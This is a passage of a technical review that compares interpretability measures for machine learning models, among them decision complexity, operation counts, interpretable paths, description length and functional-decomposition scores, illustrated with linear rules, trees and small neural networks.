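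The rule for trees measures something closer to the size of the model than to the work of using it. One could defend that as a reasonable thing to measure, since nobody knows in advance which path a new case will take and the whole tree has to be at hand. For nearest neighbours, however, Jo and colleagues' rule measures the work. They count every training case because a person would have to compare the new case with each one, and they explicitly set aside faster algorithms that skip some comparisons. By the same reasoning, a tree's score would be the length of the path.

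Counting only what a model uses for one prediction would remove the oddest result in the table. It would put the tree far below the network, in line with the simulatability ratings. The standard tree on Adult has 5,101 nodes on average, and a balanced tree of that size has paths of 11 or 12 tests. Real trees are lopsided and have some longer paths, but a typical case still passes through only a small part of the tree, whereas the network uses all 1,300 of its connections for every prediction.

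A different problem with the rule for linear models is that it counts every feature in the data, even those with a coefficient of zero. These features contribute nothing to any prediction, so the word "minimum" in the definition should exclude them. Under the rule, the SLIM model for violent crime, which used 14 of 108 features, would score 108, the same as a linear model that used all of them. By contrast, features that a tree never tests add nothing to its score. The rule probably did no harm in Jo and colleagues' experiments, because standard logistic regression seldom produces coefficients of exactly zero. It would matter a great deal in a comparison between a sparse linear model and a tree.

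Reporting more than one number and skipping the inactive parts is a fairly simple remedy for both problems. HUGIML (2026), a software package for training classifiers, does this. For a tree, it counts the leaves, the conditions on all the paths from root to leaf, and the conditions on the path that a particular case follows. By these rules, the majority tree has 6 leaves and 16 conditions across all its paths, and a single prediction uses 2 or 3 conditions. The package ignores coefficients within a trillionth of zero. It covers linear models, single trees, several kinds of tree ensemble and some rule-based and additive models. It has no counter for neural networks, and it returns no score for a model whose structure it can't count reliably. Its counts are therefore more careful than decision complexity but less universal.

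### From parameters to formulas

Later work has stretched the definition further. In *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles*, Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst (2025) search for short mathematical formulas that predict a chosen point in the range of possible outcomes, such as the fuel use that 90% of flights stay below. They cite decision complexity as a measure that works across model families and remark that recent work generally calls the idea "parsimony", but they compute a weighted count of all the symbols in a formula. Features, constants, and plus, minus and multiplication signs count 1 each, division and squaring 2, sines and cosines 3, and logarithms, exponentials and square roots 4. This count includes symbols that are not parameters, such as plus signs, so it is a different measure from decision complexity.

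They compared their formulas with linear models and trees on 122 data sets. For predictions of the median, the average scores were 10.0 for the formulas, 19.5 for the linear models and 323.5 for the trees, and the formulas also had the lowest prediction error. But the linear models were given one point per feature plus one for the constant term, and the trees one point per node. A linear model with three features scores 4 this way, but the same model written as a formula scores 13, because it has three features, four constants, three multiplications and three additions.

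Formulas get a point for every symbol, so the mismatch works against them and doesn't explain their low scores. Those scores are probably due partly to the training settings. The search limited formulas to a size of 20. The standard procedure for the trees had no such limit, and a tree grew to over 12,000 nodes on a data set with more than 40,000 cases. The linear models generally kept a coefficient for every feature, and scored 124 on a data set with 124 features. Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst acknowledge that their score is only a proxy, and they didn't ask readers whether a formula with ten points is easier to follow than a sum of twenty terms.

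They also compared their method with LightGBM, a program that combines hundreds or thousands of trees, but gave it no score. The rule for forests, which only requires adding up the nodes, would have covered it. Leaving the cell blank is understandable, because nobody would read such a model, but it leaves the one model they classed as a black box off the common scale.

### Counting the steps of a calculation

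The runtime operation count avoids some of these problems by counting the operations a model performs during a single prediction. Slack and colleagues rewrote the prediction code for trees, logistic regression and neural networks in plain Python, because the standard versions rely heavily on compiled code that is hard to inspect. They changed the compiled Python files so that a tracing function ran at every elementary instruction. The function counted arithmetic operations, including memory lookups, separately from true-or-false operations such as comparisons.

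In a tree, each test takes three operations: one to look up a value, one to check whether the current node is a leaf, and one to choose the branch. Slack and colleagues give an example with two inputs to the same tree. One reaches a leaf after five tests and takes 17 operations, and the other reaches a leaf after ten tests and takes 32. Both figures fit

operations = 3 × number of tests + 2

where the last two operations are the lookup and the leaf check at the end of the path. The score therefore belongs to a model together with an input, and a tree has a range of scores. Logistic regression and neural networks do the same calculation for every input, so each has only one.

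Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 participants online to test whether the count predicts what people can do. Each participant saw a tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network in random order. The models were trained on different artificial data sets with two, three or five features. Participants first worked out each model's answer for a given input. They then answered a "what if" question, which asked what the model's answer would be if the input changed slightly. The tree was shown as a diagram, and the other models as worksheets that led participants through each multiplication and addition, with one page per layer for the network. For the "what if" question, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them.

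Half of the correct answers were "yes" and half "no", and the small change to the input altered the answer half the time. Someone who guessed, or who always assumed nothing had changed, would therefore be right about 50% of the time. The analysis covers the 930 participants who passed a check on basic addition and said they had tried to answer correctly.

| Model | Correct simulation | Correct "what if" answer | Both correct |
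|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did clearly better with trees than with logistic regression or networks. In the simulation task, the gap between logistic regression and networks was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In the "what if" task, the gap was larger than chance would explain, and participants' answers about networks were statistically indistinguishable from guesses. The simulation results for the two models may have been similar because their worksheets were similar.

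Slack and colleagues preregistered the predictions that time would rise and accuracy would fall as the operation count increased. Time did rise, most clearly in the simulation task, and some participants spent more than half an hour on a network. Slack and colleagues admit that the increase is perhaps unsurprising, since the worksheets had people carry out the operations one by one.

The result for accuracy is weaker. Accuracy fell clearly as the count rose among trees, but showed no clear trend within logistic regression or within networks. The paper's abstract reports the decline without saying that it was clear only among trees. Slack and colleagues suggest that the range of counts within logistic regression and within networks may have been too narrow to show an effect. They had planned to widen the range by including a data set with ten features, but dropped it because some people in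 the pilot studies took so long.

A bigger obstacle to using the count across families is that every network took more operations than every logistic regression. When people did worse with networks, the cause could have been the number of operations or something else about networks, such as their meaningless intermediate values, and the data can't separate the two. The trees also had a different kind of display, which further complicates the comparison.

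Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to understand models with more than about 100 operations, but the networks were the only models they tested that were that large. A fairer test would compare trees and networks with the same number of operations. By the formula above, a path of 33 tests through a tree takes 101 operations, and following 33 yes-or-no questions is probably easier than working through a network with as many operations. The experimenters left out such large trees because they take up too much space to display.

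The study gives good evidence that longer paths in trees take more time to follow and lead to more mistakes. It doesn't establish that a tree and a network with equal counts are equally easy to follow, which would have to be true for the counts to be comparable across models.

### The majority example scored twice

In the majority example, Jo and colleagues' rules give the linear rule a score of 3 for its three features, or 4 if the threshold counts too. The tree scores 11 for its five tests and six leaves. The network scores 8 for its six connections from the inputs to the hidden units and two from the hidden units to the output.

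The formula for trees gives 8 operations when x1 and x2 agree and 11 when the tree has to test x3. Operations in the other two models must be counted by hand. Each multiplication by a weight, addition, subtraction, use of max and comparison counts as one operation. The linear rule takes three multiplications, two additions and a comparison, for a total of 6. A hidden unit takes three multiplications, two additions, one subtraction and one max, so the two units take 14. Combining their outputs takes two multiplications and an addition, and comparing the result with 0.5 to get a yes-or-no answer brings the total to 18.

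| Model | Decision complexity | Operations for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 3 (4 with the threshold) | 6 |
| Tree | 11 | 8 or 11 |
| Network | 8 | 18 |

The tree and the network swap ranks between the two measures. The tree is the hardest of the three by decision complexity, which includes paths that a given case never visits, while the network is the hardest by operation count because every input goes through all of it.

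The disagreement grows with the number of features. To find the majority among seven features, a tree that stops as soon as the answer is settled uses 139 nodes, while a network of the same design as before uses 16 connections. But classifying a case takes only four to seven tests in the tree, or 14 to 23 operations, compared with 34 operations in the network.

The positions of the linear rule and the tree in the table depend on which operations are counted. The tree's count includes memory lookups and leaf checks, while the hand count for the other models omits such steps. If only comparisons count, the tree takes 2 or 3 operations and falls below the linear rule. This version is arguably closer to human effort, because a person reading a diagram can see at a glance that a node is a leaf. But the linear rule's three multiplications are all by 1, and no reader would perform them. Without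 them, the rule takes 3 operations and the two models are almost level.

### How the written form changes the count

Rewriting a model can affect the count more than these bookkeeping details do. The majority tree tests x3 twice, once on each branch where x1 and x2 disagree, and both tests lead to the same answers. Joining the two branches at a single x3 test removes one test and two leaves, reducing the node count from 11 to 8. Merging the remaining leaves that give the same answer leaves four tests and two leaves, or 6 nodes. The result is no longer strictly a tree, because some branches rejoin, but it runs the same tests in the same order and gives the same answer for every input. Measured by decision complexity, the original tree is harder than the network, but the rewritten version is easier.

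The operation count doesn't change in this case because the paths are as long as before. Other rewritings do change it. Both hidden units of the network first add x1, x2 and x3. If we compute this sum once and drop the multiplications by 1 and −1, the network takes two additions, three subtractions, two uses of max and one comparison. The total falls from 18 operations to 8, which is also the count for the shortest path through the tree under Slack and colleagues' formula.

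A model can even be converted into one from another family. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that turns a network into a tree with exactly the same output, provided that the units' functions consist of straight pieces, as max(0, z) does. Within a region of inputs where each unit stays on one of its pieces, the whole network is linear, so a tree can first determine which region an input is in and then apply that region's linear formula.

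For the majority network, the tree first tests whether x1 + x2 + x3 is greater than 1. If not, both hidden units are at zero and the output is 0. If it is, the tree tests whether the sum is greater than 2. If so, both units are active and the output is always 1. Otherwise, only h1 is active, and the output is the sum minus 1. This tree has two tests and three leaves, so it would score 5 under the rule for trees, while the network scores 8. Most of the difference is an artifact of counting each test as one node even though it involves adding three features. Monke and colleagues warn that such trees may be too complex to understand, and they use them mainly to calculate how much each feature contributes to the output.

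A tree can also be converted into a network. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) describes a network that makes exactly the same decisions as a given tree. For each test in the tree, the network needs one adjustable weight per feature and one for the threshold. The majority tree, with five tests on three features, would become a network with 20 adjustable weights and some fixed connections. The linear rule computes the same function with three coefficients.

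One response is to read "minimum" in the definition of decision complexity more strictly and count the parameters of the smallest equivalent model of any form. The score would then not depend on how someone wrote the model down. But all three majority models would get the same score, so the measure would no longer distinguish a clear model from an obscure one that computes the same thing. Finding the smallest equivalent model can also be computationally very hard.

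The alternative is to write every model in the same plain style before counting. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, tried this with policies, which are models that choose an action in each situation, such as which way to push a cart. They trained about 40,000 small policies (linear models, ordinary trees, trees that test weighted sums, and small networks) to imitate large neural networks. They then "unfolded" each small policy into a Python program that spells out every calculation in sequence. A linear policy that had been a single call to a software library became a few lines of explicit sums and comparisons.

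Each program had two scores: its running time for one decision, which stood for the effort of working out a single answer, and its size in bytes, which stood for the effort of reading the entire policy. Before unfolding, policies of the same family scored almost the same however many parameters they had, which contradicts the evidence that people find larger trees harder. After unfolding, the scores separated large policies from small ones. Trees did better than networks on running time, but a network could do better on program size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The majority example shows the same reversal. Kohler and colleagues concluded that no family is the most interpretable on both scores, and kept both.

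They did not test any readers themselves, and relied on agreement with earlier user studies. Running time is also an odd measure of human effort. A Python program takes about as long to multiply two decimals as to compare them, while most people can compare −30.83 with 22.592 at once but need pen and paper to multiply them. Weights fitted to people's answers, like those Virgolin and colleagues used for formulas, could correct for this.

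Unfolding also requires deciding which operations the common language contains. Kohler and colleagues chose sums, products and comparisons of single numbers. The linear rule, the tree and the network could all shrink to the same single call if the language had a built-in majority function.

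## Measures that need a chosen vocabulary: interpretable steps and description length

Two general measures of interpretability each have a single definition for all model families, but the user must choose a vocabulary before either can be computed. The interpretable-path measure counts the small changes that lead from the simplest possible model to the model in question, and the user specifies which changes count as small. Description length is the length of the shortest description of a model in a language the user specifies.

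### Building a model in steps

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, start from the observation that people usually read a linear model one coefficient at a time and a tree one node at a time from the root, so the model in the reader's mind gradually becomes more complex.

To formalise this, they take a set of models and give each model m a cost c(m), such as its average squared error or the number of cases it misclassifies. A step neighbourhood S(m) contains every model that is one interpretable step away from m. An interpretable path starts at the simplest model, m₀, and moves one step at a time:

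m₀ → m₁ → m₂ → ... → m_K, where each m_k belongs to S(m_{k−1})

Many paths can lead to the same model. Once there is a way to score paths, with lower scores for more interpretable ones, a model's score is that of its best path:

loss(m) = the smallest loss(path) over all paths that end at m

If no path reaches the model, its loss is infinite.

The simplest way to score a path is to count its steps. Suppose m₀ is the linear model with every coefficient at zero, and a step may change one coefficient. A model with three non-zero coefficients then takes at least three steps, and three are enough, so path length equals the L0 norm. If m₀ is a tree with no tests and a step splits one leaf into two, path length equals the number of splits. The same idea covers clustering, which sorts cases into groups without known answers. Starting from one group and splitting one group per step, it takes K − 1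 steps to reach K groups. (Bersimas and colleagues give the score as K, but the difference of one doesn't affect any ranking.)

The choice of step can change these results. Bertsimas and colleagues also consider a step that changes one coefficient by one point, which suits scoring systems like CHADS₂. CHADS₂ scores 5 when each step sets one coefficient, but 6 with one-point steps, because a previous stroke is worth two points. A model with a coefficient of 0.8137 has an infinite loss under the one-point rule, since whole points can't add up to that value. In their companion paper on linear models, they call the step a modelling choice that encodes what a user considers a simple building block.

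### Paths of equal length

Path length, like the counts it reproduces, does not reflect how accurate the model is after each step. Bertsimas and colleagues trained two trees to tell apart two species of iris from the length and width of their petals. Both trees have three splits, so both score 3, and both misclassify two of the 50 flowers. But the first split of one tree already separates the species fairly well, while the first split of the other leaves many errors for later splits to correct.

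The model of a child's age, 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, has an average squared error of 0.25, compared with 2.04 when both coefficients are zero. A reader can learn it one feature at a time, in either order. After the first step, the error is 1.13 if the reader starts with height and 4.74 if the reader starts with weight. The second error is worse than that of having no model, because the reader must temporarily believe that heavier children are younger. The order also affects how the reader interprets the negative coefficient. If weight comes second, the coefficient seems like a correction, because the model predicts that the heavier of two children of the same height is younger.

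A third path sets the height coefficient to 1.70, adds weight, and then raises the height coefficient to 2.12. The errors after the three steps are 0.60, 0.43 and 0.25. This path is longer, but its first step is much more accurate.

One could also require each step to reduce the error as much as possible. This greedy approach reaches an error of 0.42 after one step but only 0.39 after two, and it ends at a different model from the other paths. Bertsimas and colleagues think it is hard to say whether the greedy path is more interpretable than the two-step path that begins with height, because the greedy path has a lower error after one step but a higher error after two.

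### Scoring the whole path

Instead of settling that question, Bersimas and colleagues set two conditions that any reasonable path score should meet. They write the errors along a path as a sequence and fill the places after the last step with zeros. A score is coherent if

1. two paths with the same sequence of errors get the same loss, and
2. a path whose error is no higher than another's at every position gets a loss that is no higher.

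The zeros mean that removing the last step never increases the loss. Path length is coherent. Any coherent score must rate the height-first path to the age model at least as highly as the weight-first path, but the conditions don't determine how the height-first path compares with the greedy one.

A weighted sum of the errors also meets both conditions. To avoid choosing a separate weight for every step, Bersimas and colleagues use powers of a single positive number, γ:

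loss(path) = γ·c(m₁) + γ²·c(m₂) + ... + γᴷ·c(m_K)

A small γ puts most of the weight on the early steps. A large γ puts it on the late steps, and makes every additional step expensive. Bersimas and colleagues prove that as γ grows without limit, the score ranks models by their number of steps and breaks ties by their error. As γ approaches zero, it favours greedy paths. Applying the formula to the four paths for the age example gives:

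| Path | Errors after each step | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height, then weight | 1.13, 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.38 | 36.3 |
| Weight, then height | 4.74, 0.25 | 2.43 | 4.99 | 72.4 |
| Height, weight, height again | 0.60, 0.43, 0.25 | 0.44 | 1.28 | 299 |
| Greedy (a different model) | 0.42, 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 43.2 |

With γ = 1, the three-step path beats both two-step paths to the same model, so the shortest explanation is no longer the best. With γ = 10, the three-step path is by far the worst of the four. Bertsimas and colleagues leave γ to the user and offer no evidence about which value matches real readers.

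The result also depends on what counts as a step. The paper mentions a version in which each step adds one feature and may reset all the coefficients. Under that rule, the age example has a two-step path that starts with the greedy path's error of 0.42 and ends with the accurate path's error of 0.25. This removes the conflict between the two paths, but only because changing the height coefficient while adding weight now counts as one step.

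A more basic objection is that the first condition requires two paths with the same errors to get the same loss, so the difficulty of the individual steps can't affect the score. Adding a coefficient for height counts the same as adding one for an anonymous engineered feature if both reduce the error by the same amount. The score also depends on the data, so a linear model becomes "less interpretable" when someone evaluates it on noisier cases, even though its coefficients are unchanged.

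### The frontier between accuracy and interpretability

With a loss for every model, one can look for models that offer the best trade-offs. A model is on the frontier if no other model is better on error or interpretability without being worse on the other. Bersimas and colleagues find such models by minimising

c(m) + λ × loss(m)

for different values of λ. When λ is zero, only accuracy matters, and as λ rises, the search accepts more error for an easier path. (The method can miss frontier models where the curve isn't bowl-shaped.) Jo and colleagues measured the price of interpretability as a gap in accuracy between small trees and complex models. Here it is a curve within one set of models, and its shape depends on the choice of steps and γ.

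They tried this on data from California schools in 1998–99, where the task was to predict each school's average test score from ten features. They assumed that someone already had a model that used only the percentage of pupils who qualified for a reduced-price lunch, and made this the starting point m₀. Its error was 0.122, while the best linear model with all ten features had an error of 0.095. One path on the frontier, with γ = 1, took four steps:

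| Step | Change | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Lunch coefficient is −0.87 | 0.122 |
| 1 | Add district income, 0.23 | 0.122 |
| 2 | Change lunch coefficient to −0.59 | 0.117 |
| 3 | Add percentage of English learners, −0.18 | 0.099 |
| 4 | Add spending per pupil, 0.07 | 0.097 |

Four steps captured roughly nine-tenths of the possible improvement. The first step brought almost no improvement by itself but prepared for the later ones. A greedy path did better at first but did not reach the lowest error. Adding the best model's coefficients one by one worked well only after all of them had been added.

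The framework starts from an existing model, which is useful because it makes the score relative to what the reader already knows. A measure like the L0 norm gives the new model the same score whether the reader has used the lunch model for years or has never seen it.

The companion paper gives a second example, using the number of trips on a bike-sharing system over 731 days. Bertsimas and colleagues imagined a planner who wants a sparse model but doesn't yet know how many features to allow, with any number from one to seven equally likely. They searched for the path with the lowest average error over the seven steps and got 0.145, compared with 0.150 for a series of seven models chosen with the lasso. The difference in error is small, but the path takes only seven numbers to write down, because each step adds one new coefficient and leaves the rest unchanged. The lasso series revises the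 old coefficients whenever it adds a feature, so it takes 1 + 2 + ... + 7 = 28. A planner would probably find the path easier to read, but Bertsimas and colleagues didn't test this with people.

### The shortest description

Counting the numbers needed to write down a series of models is an informal use of description length. The general version, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares sequences of 10,000 bits. A one-line loop can print 0001 repeated 2,500 times. If the sequence comes from tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program will almost certainly be about as long as the sequence, because there is no pattern that a shorter program could use.

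The length of a model's shortest description is defined for every model family, because any model can be written as a string. It is hard to use as an interpretability measure for two reasons. First, no program can find the shortest description of every string, so in practice compressing the string gives only an upper bound on the length. Second, the length depends on the programming language used for the description.

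The invariance theorem limits the effect of the language. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant C such that

|K_A(s) − K_B(s)| ≤ C for every string s

where K_A(s) is the length of the shortest program for s in language A. The proof is short. Someone can write an interpreter in A that runs programs written in B. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for s gives an A program for s, which is longer by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. C depends on the two languages but not on s, so for very long strings it hardly matters.

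For short strings, the constant C can decide the ranking. A change of language may lengthen one string's description by up to C and shorten another's by up to C, so the theorem guarantees their order only if the original gap is larger than 2C. With interpreters of 1,000 bits, the gap must exceed 2,000 bits. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, note that C can be arbitrarily large, and that for any two strings of different complexity one can construct a general-purpose machine that reverses their order. This can be done by building the more complex string into the machine and giving it a very short name. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which develops a computable version of the measure, likewise notes that for any single sequence, some machine makes it minimally complex.

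This is a problem for interpretability because the models people might hope to understand are mostly small. A network with a million unrelated weights will have a longer description than a five-test tree in any language that isn't rigged to favour the network. But the theorem doesn't settle whether a five-test tree is simpler than a three-term linear rule, since their description lengths are much closer.

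The order of the majority models can change without any rigging. Suppose the reader already knows which family a model belongs to, and each family has its own simple code. The tree's code uses one bit per node to mark it as a test or a leaf, two bits per test to identify the feature, and one bit per leaf to give the answer. The five tests and six leaves take 11 + 10 + 6 = 27 bits. The linear rule needs three coefficients and a threshold. (With binary features, a threshold of 1 works as well as 1.5.) The network needs eight weights and the two numbers that its hidden units subtract.

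| Model | 8 bits per number | 2 bits per number |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 32 | 8 |
| Tree | 27 | 27 |
| Network | 80 | 20 |

Two bits are enough because every number in the linear rule and the network is 1, −1 or −2. The tree has the shortest description when each number takes 8 bits and the longest when each takes 2. Grünwald warns more generally that the description length of a fixed hypothesis can be very large under one code and quite short under another, so a procedure based on it may become arbitrary.

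One might reply that only natural languages should count. To look for evidence that natural languages agree, Delahaye and Zenil ran 4,096 very small Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape) and 256 cellular automata, which update a row of cells by a fixed local rule. They recorded how often each kind of system produced each three-bit string, on the principle that simple strings should appear more often. After they grouped strings that were mirror images or had their zeros and ones swapped, the two kinds of system ranked the groups identically. This is some reason to think that natural languages agree more than the worst case allows. But three-bit strings are very different from predictive models, and a language that is natural for a machine may not be natural for a reader.

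### Describing a model by its parts

The shortest program that outputs a model's answers is the same for all three majority models, because they all produce the string 00010111. A description can distinguish them only if it includes how each model computes its answers.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a measure that does this. Their subject is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network into parts that people can understand, but the definition applies to any model that one can draw as a diagram of boxes and wires. Each box is a computation, and each wire carries a result to the next box. The compositional description length of an explanation is

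representation cost + interpretation cost

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring diagram and the contents of each box. It depends only on the model and the code. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to describe how to translate the boxes' behaviour into human concepts. Gauderis and colleagues call this cost subjective because it depends on what the interpreter already knows.

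They prove that the sum is an upper limit on the length of the shortest version of the explanation. They also require the explanation to be faithful, meaning that someone who has it must be able to reconstruct what each box does, within a set tolerance. Without this requirement, one could call every box "a mathematical function", which would be short and true but useless.

Their worked example is a small linear classifier with 64 input features and four outputs, two for kinds of animal and two for colours. Each parameter counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire as 16. Treated as one large box, the classifier has 256 parameters. The original form has an animal pathway and a colour pathway, with an unnecessary wire carrying information from the first to the second. Removing that wire separates the pathways without changing the outputs. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation with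 80 bits for each box or wire.

| Form | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Bits at 16 per box or wire | Bits at 80 per box or wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 | 2,288 |
| Linked pathways | 10 | 208 | 1,824 | 2,464 |
| Separate pathways | 9 | 200 | 1,744 | 2,320 |

Gauderis and colleagues remark that the constants matter less than the direction of the result. This is right for the two forms with pathways, because removing the wire saves both wiring and parameters, however many bits a wire takes. In the comparison with the large box, though, the direction depends on the constants. Splitting the box into separate pathways saves 56 parameters but adds six boxes and wires, so it shortens the description only if each box or wire takes fewer bits than about nine parameters. If each takes 80 bits, the same as ten parameters, the large box has the shortest description, even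 though a reader learns least about the model from it.

These figures cover only the representation cost, and the example doesn't quantify the interpretation cost. Gauderis and colleagues argue that separating the pathways doesn't raise the interpretation cost, which is plausible for a change that removes an irrelevant connection. They show that, in general, a shorter representation improves the total only if it saves at least as much as any increase in interpretation cost. Removing the wire saves 80 bits, so if the new boxes had taken 100 more bits to interpret, the explanation would have become longer.

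They also state that compression always helps if the code assigns shorter descriptions to forms that are easier to interpret. This is correct, but whoever designs the code must already know which forms those are. Gauderis and colleagues suggest favouring properties such as sparsity, low dimensionality and hierarchy, because they conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system. Their proofs don't rely on this conjecture, but using the measure as a guide to human understanding does. Testing the conjecture would take the same kind of experiments with readers that simpler counts need.

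### How many coefficients equal one split

The majority example shows what happens when someone uses interpretable paths to compare families.

| Model | What one step does | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | Sets one coefficient | 3 |
| Tree | Splits one leaf | 5 |
| Network | Adds one hidden unit with its connections | 2 |
| Network | Sets one connection weight | 8 |

The network is the simplest of the three models if a step adds a unit and the most complex if a step sets a weight. Both steps are reasonable, since someone designing a network thinks in units, while someone computing its output by hand has to deal with every weight. Bertsimas and colleagues leave this choice to the user, and they draw each frontier within a single family, where all the models share one kind of step. Comparing families also requires a way to convert between different kinds of step, which their framework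 does not provide.

With three features, the tree's five splits are as complex as the linear rule's three coefficients if each split counts as 0.6 of a coefficient. If a split counts for less, the tree is simpler. The tree grows much faster than the linear rule as features are added, so the break-even rate falls to about 0.26 with five features and 0.1 with seven. If readers needed a fifth as long for a split as for a coefficient, the tree would be simpler than the linear rule for three or five features but more complex for seven.

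Weighting the steps by their errors doesn't supply the rate. If each step is weighted by the number of wrong answers it leaves on the eight inputs, with γ = 1, the tree's best path leaves 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 errors, for a loss of 6. The direct path to the linear rule sets each coefficient to 1 in turn, with the threshold fixed at 1.5. It leaves 4, 2 and 0 errors, also for a loss of 6. A longer path to the same rule sets the first coefficient to 2, adds the others, and then reduces the first to 1. It leaves 2, 2, 1 and 0 errors, for a loss of 5. The two models have almost equal losses, but the calculation compares only how quickly the errors fall, not how hard a coefficient or a split is to understand.

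Description length measures everything in bits, but the choice of code still sets an exchange rate between different kinds of components. In the simple code for the majority tree, each split adds five bits: three for the new test and two for the extra leaf. A coefficient takes 8 bits or 2, depending on the precision, so it is worth either 1.6 splits or 0.4. Gauderis and colleagues set a similar rate when they count one wire as much as two parameters. Using bits makes the lengths of coefficients, splits and wires comparable, but it doesn't show whether equal lengths take readers equal effort to understand.

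## Measures that look only at a model's behaviour

A behavioural measure depends only on a model's outputs, so it doesn't require a way to convert between coefficients, splits and wires. To compute one, a program feeds inputs to the model, records the outputs, and scores how complicated the relationship between them is. This works for any model that someone can query, including one that runs on a company's server with secret code.

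### Splitting a function into effects

Most behavioural measures rely on functional decomposition, which splits a model's input-output function into effects of single features and effects of their combinations. For a model with p features,

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + ... + f₁₂...ₚ(x₁, ..., xₚ)

Here f₀ is the average prediction. Each fⱼ is a main effect, the contribution of feature j by itself. Each fⱼₖ is an interaction, the part of the joint effect of features j and k that remains after subtracting their main effects. Later terms involve three or more features.

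*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) uses the function x1 + x3 + x2x3 − 2x2x3x4 as an example. If the features are independent and average zero, x1 has only a main effect, x2 and x4 matter only through interactions, and x3 has both kinds of effect. A popular method of ranking features gives x1 and x3 equal importance, which hides the difference between them.

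One can split the same function in many ways, because any amount subtracted from one term can be added to another. A decomposition therefore needs a rule that fixes the terms. When the features are independent, the usual rule is functional ANOVA, which defines each feature's main effect as the average prediction at a given value of that feature, minus f₀. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) notes that the terms are then uncorrelated. Their variances add up to the variance of the predictions, so the share of that variance due to interactions is well defined.

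### Features, interactions and curves

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, proposed three measures. They estimated main effects with accumulated local effects (ALE). At each value of a feature, ALE averages how much the prediction changes for nearby cases when the feature moves by a small step. It then adds up these changes along the feature's range and shifts the resulting curve so that it averages zero. Molnar and colleagues chose ALE because it takes little computation and doesn't require knowing how the features vary together.

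The number of features used (NF) counts the features that can change a prediction. For each feature, the program draws M cases from the data, replaces that feature's value with a different one from another case, and checks whether any prediction changes. The test can miss a feature that rarely matters, but it never counts one that has no effect. On decision trees for house prices, the count was off by an average of 0.28 features with M = 10, 0.02 with M = 50 and zero with M = 500.

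Interaction strength (IAS) is the error that remains when the sum of the ALE main effects stands in for the full model, relative to the total variation in the predictions:

IAS = Σ (f(x) − f_main(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f₀)²

where f_main is f₀ plus all the ALE main effects, and the sums run over the cases in the data. An IAS of 0 means that the main effects reproduce every prediction.

Main effect complexity (MEC) describes the shape of the curves. The program approximates each ALE curve with straight segments, adding segments until they explain at least 95% of the curve's variance or reach a preset limit. It then flattens any segment whose slope isn't needed. The score for feature j is

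MECⱼ = number of segments + number of non-zero slopes − 1

A straight line scores 1, and so does a single step between two flat segments. A curve that needs two sloping segments scores 3. The model's MEC is the average over its features, weighted by the variance of each main effect.

Molnar and colleagues applied the measures to seven types of model on four regression data sets. Linear and additive models had an IAS of 0, as they should. Small trees did worse than one might expect, given that a tree of depth 2 has at most three tests. On data about superconductors, a depth-2 tree that used three features had an IAS of 0.22, almost as high as the 0.25 of a random forest that used all 81 features. On data about abalone, a depth-2 tree that used one feature had the highest MEC of all seven models, 3.0, compared with 1.7 for the forest. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore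 a model's structure and can be large for short trees.

### A search across families

Because the three measures apply to any model, a program can use them to search several families of models at once. Molnar and colleagues did this with models that predict the quality of 4,870 white wines, rated from 0 to 10, from 11 chemical properties. The search covered trees, random forests, support vector machines, regularised linear models, boosted trees (which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) and boosted additive models. They ran it for 500 iterations to minimise NF, MEC, IAS and the average absolute error of the predictions.

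It returned 27 models, none of which was worse than another on all four criteria. Their errors ranged from 0.41 to 0.63, NF from 1 to 11, MEC from 1 to 9, and IAS from 0 to 0.71. Molnar and colleagues present four of them in detail:

| Model | Average error | NF | MEC | IAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 8 | 0.41 | 11 | 4.2 | 0.64 |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 0.52 | 11 | 4.5 | 0.20 |
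| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Single tree | 0.59 | 4 | 2 | 0.20 |

Much of the most accurate model's behaviour comes from interactions between features, so 11 separate effect curves would summarise it badly. The support vector machine behaves like a linear model, while the single tree uses fewer features but has interactions. The table doesn't determine which of these two is more interpretable. The measures put different families of models on the same three scales, but the user still has to decide how much each scale matters.

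### Counting interactions and non-monotone features

Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, replaced the last two measures with counts. Each of their three scores is a proportion:

NF = features that can change the prediction / all features

NI = pairs of features that interact / all pairs

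NNM = features with a non-monotone effect / all features

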